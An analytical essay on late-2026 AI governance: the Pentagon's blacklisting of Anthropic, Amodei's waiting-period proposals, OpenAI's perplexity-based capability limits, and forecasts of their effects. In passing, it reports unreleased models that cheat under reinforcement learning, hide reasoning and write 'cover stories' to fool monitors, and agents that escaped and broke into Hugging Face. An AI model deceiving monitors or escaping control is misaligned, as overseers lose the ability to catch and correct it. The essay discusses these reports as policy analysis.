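On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and found the Pentagon's decision reasonable. It took seriously Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. That is a fair reason for an army not to rely on a supplier, and many people would rather have an elected government than a company decide which lawful uses are acceptable. But neither court ordered Anthropic to drop its limits, because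 the judges were deciding only how far the government could go in response to them.

A lab can cooperate with the government by sharing information, accepting limits, or doing whatever it is asked, but people often praise or blame labs without distinguishing these. Anthropic shared information when it told the NSA about its discoveries, which meant giving up some secrecy but left it free to continue. OpenAI accepted a limit when it gave GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. A company that did whatever the government asked would also have had to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. When labs offer to slow down if governments act, they are offering to accept limits, not to obey every request. Obeying could even require them to break a promise. Suppose an intelligence agency asked the makers of Heron, the fictional model from earlier, for a version without its safeguards against weapons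 work. If the lab's safety framework required those safeguards for every user, the lab would have to refuse to keep its promise.

Anthropic's refusal is some of the stronger evidence that a lab will lose money to keep a limit. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, at least ten times the value of the contract. However, it made that estimate during a lawsuit, and the dispute did not stop its share offering in November. The limits also concern what customers may do with a model, so the dispute is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would delay a dangerous one.

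The government penalized Anthropic for keeping a restriction, whereas the penalty in the two-lab example falls on the lab that races. Any rival willing to accept the Pentagon's terms stood to gain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. If the ruling stands, a lab that sells to the military will have to weigh any limit it sets on its models against the risk of a similar designation.

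## The rival proposals of 30 November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. On 30 November, the leaders of both companies published proposals for limiting AI development. Amodei mainly wants to control how fast AI improves, while Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable it becomes relative to people.

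The researchers who spoke to Mills worried that reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat. They also worried that the most advanced models show less of their reasoning, and some have reportedly written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Both companies rely on reading models' reasoning to catch misbehavior.

Some employees think the problems can be fixed, and others want to stop training new models. Staff have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent misuse by customers, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran mostly on a model OpenAI never meant to release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned a delay in pretraining a recent model. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. The sources are anonymous and "many"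 is vague, but neither company disputed the account in the replies Mills quotes.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei called his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In it he outlines a federal law with five elements, much of which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
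- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A waiting period would prevent a company from using a new model immediately to build better ones.
- The government would control the pace of the frontier. Amodei favors blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

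The government could block training and internal use as well as public release. California's SB 53 gives the state no such power, and the White House accord does not hold back any model. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined procedure instead of making "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic made much the same demand in June, after the Commerce Department's order.

He also opposes using a federal law to cancel stronger state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that a company should remain liable for harm it carelessly causes, even if it complied with the law. These positions would expose Anthropic to more legal risk than a single national rule would, which weakens the charge that it wants regulation to protect itself. They don't fully answer the charge, because large companies can afford to follow many rules at once.

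### How a waiting period would work

A waiting period is a set time after training during which a company may not use a new model to make later models more capable. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first and would let a qualified agency extend the period substantially.

He proposes it because recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Labs have used AI for years to write code that filters training data, which he considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds the next, with no human understanding what they are doing. He thinks AI can't do that yet but may be able to soon. A rule that separates these activities would be hard to write, and counting days is easier.

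Suppose a lab finishes training Heron, the fictional model from earlier, on 1 March, and finishes a new model every eight weeks. With a 60-day wait, the lab could not use Heron for capability research until 30 April. It would have finished Heron's successor four days before that, on 26 April. Heron could help only with the model after that, so people would have studied each model for two months before it contributed to another. A 14-day wait would leave the lab six of the eight weeks to use Heron to help develop its successor.

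The lab could continue its research with older models during the waiting period, so the wait would slow progress without stopping it. It could also use Heron for safety research, although the boundary between safety and capabilities research is unclear. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more capable.

Amodei's legal version would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a lab could try to avoid it by improving its models in small steps. Ten updates that each improved a model by 3% would improve it by 34% in total, but each might be too small to count as significant. The rule would also need to specify when training ends, because a lab can use an early version of a model while it continues to train the final one.

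### What Anthropic has done so far

Amodei did not wait for a law before taking some steps, which he calls voluntary and hopes to formalize over time.

| Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Done, and continuing |
| Delay to the next model's pretraining of at least six weeks, from November to January | Begun |
| Moving researchers from capabilities to safety work | Begun |
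| 14-day waiting period for each model that "advances the frontier" | Promised, as an experiment |

Anthropic chose the delay because it wanted better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It is using the weeks mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI's halts in July and September followed escapes by its agents.

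The delay is also more than Anthropic's policy required. Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

How much the company gave up is harder to establish. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter asked whether this was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on their later training anyway, in which case the pause would have delayed very little. Another commenter answered that somebody inside would expose a fake pause. That is plausible, since more than two dozen people had just talked to Axios, but it would be better for an outsider to compare the delay with Anthropic's earlier training schedule. METR's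 team inside the company could presumably do this.

There is less evidence about staff. A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, read the essay as describing the transfer of "a significant number of researchers" to alignment and safety. Without a number, outsiders cannot tell whether a tenth of the capability researchers moved or half of them. A transfer could be a larger sacrifice than a six-week delay, because the company loses their capabilities work for as long as they stay in alignment and safety.

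Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the essay, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had been volatile since the offering, but the rise does not support the fear that shareholders would immediately punish restraint.

The 14-day wait drew the most criticism because Amodei had just recommended at least 60 days for everyone. He acknowledges the difference, but Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes his explanation that even a limited delay prevents "the tightest version" of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next. Reece thinks the 14-day wait would prevent this. The company might also lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

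In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. After Amodei's September essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 is more accurate, and he wants to stop the car. He assumes for argument's sake that it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because research would continue during each wait.

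### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. They think it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. Their two proposed principles are "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and a requirement that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

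The first principle differs from most safety plans because it would apply even to a well-behaved model. Altman and Brockman argue that an AI vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds only for particular dangers, so a model that was far more intelligent than people but bad at biology, cyberattacks and AI research would not cross any of them. Such a model may be unlikely, but a limit on general capability would not require OpenAI to predict the danger.

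Their first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This criterion addresses the hidden reasoning that Mills's sources described. For example, if a monitor caught 95% of the sabotage that testers planted in one model's work but only 60% in its successor's, the labs might agree to go no further until the monitor again caught 95%. If the reports of "cover stories" are accurate, some unreleased models may already be near or past a sensible limit.

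But Altman and Brockman don't say where the limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They also give no timetable. They write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't name a body to make that decision.

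In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This accurately describes what the text obliges OpenAI to do now, but it is less fair to the idea. Any agreed limit has to start as a proposal, and a number that OpenAI chose alone would have given its rivals a reason to object. OpenAI could have avoided that problem by promising to observe a provisional limit itself until the others agreed on one.

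Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control, and they call this a commitment that every lab should make. They don't specify what evidence would persuade them that control was being lost, so the commitment has no trigger. They point to the September halt as proof that OpenAI will accept "a real competitive cost". They want shared rules partly so that careful labs do not fall behind, which makes most of the plan conditional.

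### What perplexity measures

OpenAI suggests measuring progress toward the limits with perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how well it predicts a text it has not seen, and a lower score is better. For a text of N tokens, where the model gave the i-th actual token probability pᵢ, the formula is:

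perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

So it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability. Take a text of four tokens, "the key was missing", and two models:

| Token | Model A's probability | −ln p | Model B's probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| key | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| was | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| missing | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
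| Average | | 1.15 | | 0.58 |

Model A's perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 3.2 equally likely tokens. Model B's is about 1.8. Researchers usually report the averages themselves, which they call log-perplexity or loss.

Perplexity also measures compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits to store a token with probability p, so this sentence would take about 6.6 bits with Model A and 3.3 with Model B. A model that predicts text well has found regularities in it, and it may have to work out part of the reasoning to predict a mathematical proof or a computer program.

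OpenAI's chief scientist favors a limit on perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued on 22 November that the various methods of building modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. He thinks surprising new abilities arise mainly from progress in compression. A limit on perplexity could catch a general advance, while a test of one ability, such as making a weapon, can only find a danger that somebody thought to test for. The limit would also apply regardless of how much of the research AI had done.

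Limits based on perplexity would also account for improvements in pretraining algorithms, which limits on computing power miss. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's data and called perplexity a natural basis for limits.

OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 on internal code that the company kept out of training. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached around 0.76, a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's methods of checking alignment to get worse in that range.

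This range may be close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the acceleration is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

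Pachocki's version of the proposal is more concrete than Altman and Brockman's. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers commit not to cross a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a "concrete milestone" in monitoring. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The promise has the right structure, with a measurable trigger and a condition for continuing, but neither has a specific value yet.

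### Kaplan's reply

Pachocki accepted that publishing the scores would show competitors where OpenAI stood. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded "in kind" with his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and offered to collaborate. OpenAI had given up some secrecy without a guarantee that others would follow, and its closest rival did so within two weeks. The exchange was a much smaller sacrifice for both companies than slowing down would be, but it is an example of one lab's disclosure encouraging another's.

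He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it: it doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning, labs can manipulate it, and a cap on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's figures illustrate the first drawback. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets OpenAI's losses beside the scores that Kaplan reports on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

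| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on capability because of what it learned in later training. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but ranks third in capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

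Mowshowitz notices a similar problem in OpenAI's curve. Pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became much better at reasoning and at working as agents. A lab could have made most of that progress without breaking a limit set just below GPT-4's loss.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress a cap would still allow. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the frontier normally gained 10 points a year, a cap would still allow about 5. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading labs' closed models. It might also change once a cap was in place, because labs would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't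 cover.

Kaplan's most serious objection is that a lab that could not make its next model better at prediction might instead train the existing one much harder to get high scores. He warns that more reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". The July breach supports his warning, since OpenAI found that reinforcement learning had strengthened some of the behavior behind it.

Labs could also manipulate the measure by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. OpenAI tests its models on code, so a lab near the limit might use less code in pretraining and add it back later. Its higher loss on the test would then understate the final model's capability.

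Comparing different labs' scores is harder still. Kaplan notes that each company uses its own codebase, so only the trends are comparable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total negative log-probability of 100. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their models' losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. That difference is as large as OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to the models that began solving open problems.

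A simple fix for the problem with tokens is to average over characters instead. A fair comparison would also need a shared test text that no lab had trained on. An outside evaluator could keep this text secret and run the test, but labs would have to give the evaluator access to their models before any safety training.

Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, so his position is closer to Kaplan's than the criticism may suggest. Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two relate more directly to losing control but are harder to measure, as Anthropic found when it tried to define its own threshold for automated research.

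### How much time the waits would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modeled Amodei's measures. Lifland reports how long each waiting period would delay both an AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and one that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
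|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland calls them highly uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only significant advances, so it would probably achieve less. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The second milestone moves further than the first, presumably because each new generation of models before it also has to wait.

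Lifland calls the effect of a 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks the wait would give a lab useful practice with this method. He would make the legal period longer than 90 days.

The six-week training delay has a much smaller effect in the model. It postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because researchers can still find better algorithms, run smaller experiments and train existing models further during the delay, and the large run then benefits from what they learned.

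This estimate also affects how much credit Anthropic deserves. If the delay hardly slows the company's progress, it is a smaller sacrifice than Amodei suggested by calling it "very substantial", though the company would still lose several weeks of revenue from the new model. But the stated purpose of the delay was to protect the weights and improve alignment, and the forecast does not measure either. A six-week delay that prevented the theft of a dangerous model could do more good than a two-month delay in which the lab fixed nothing.

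### The argument over an international pause

Lifland and his colleagues support the first three of Amodei's principles, but they would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. They argue that making the risk very small will take many years rather than one or two, because they don't expect anyone to learn soon how to align superintelligence with high confidence. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think a safe slowdown probably requires an international agreement, and that an American pause would show China that the United States was serious about one. Under their plan, if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

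Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes that people can build it safely, with very small risks if they make the right choices. He adds in parentheses that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This commitment is unilateral, but it depends entirely on the company's own beliefs, and he names no test result that would change them.

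He also defends Anthropic's place at the frontier with an argument he calls the Race to the Top. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a leading company and that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz accepts that the effect is real but thinks Anthropic's own practices are still woefully inadequate. If he is right, rivals who copied them would still be unsafe, and the acceleration would have achieved little.

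RogerDearnaley, the LessWrong commenter, makes a simple case against stopping alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Anthropic would then lower the odds by dropping out. But this comparison leaves out an agreement that slows everyone down. To extend the example with invented numbers, suppose a successful agreement would raise the chance to 95%, while a failed attempt would lose some of the lead and lower it to 75%. Trying is then worthwhile if the attempt has more than a 25% chance of success. Someone who thinks alignment needs only another year would expect less benefit from an agreement, and someone who thinks China will never agree would put the chance of success near zero.

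Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how to control the pace of domestic AI development. He prefers to cap the computing power that labs use for AI research, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputes over whether a model is safe. Inspectors could count chips more easily than judge a safety argument. Amodei's September objection about better algorithms still applies to such a cap.

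### The proposals side by side

| | Trigger | Measure | Verifier | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | A significantly more capable model, or one that crosses a threshold without matching safeguards | Days since training; tests of capability and risk | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The government could block training, internal use or release |
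| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A model that advances the frontier | Days since training | Anthropic itself, though embedded evaluators could look | Damage to its reputation |
| OpenAI's limits | Reaching a shared limit without sufficient safeguards | Perplexity and other measurements, with monitorability first | Not named | Not named |
| The AI Futures Project's pause | None; it would start as soon as possible | Whether AI research and development has stopped | For negotiators to settle | For negotiators to settle |

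Amodei's proposed law is the most complete of the proposals, but Congress would have to pass it. His company can begin its own 14-day wait without anyone's permission, but because the wait is voluntary, nobody can enforce it. OpenAI could also have acted immediately by promising to limit itself.

The two companies' ideas might work better together. A waiting period needs a rule for which models trigger it, and a measured fall in loss could provide one. For example, the wait might apply whenever a model's loss was at least 0.02 below that of the last model to complete a wait. Small falls would add up, so a company could not avoid the wait by releasing many small updates. This rule would cover GPT-4.5 but not o1, whose loss was the same as GPT-4o's. It would therefore need a second trigger based on overall capability, such as a rise of five points on an index that an outside evaluator calculates.
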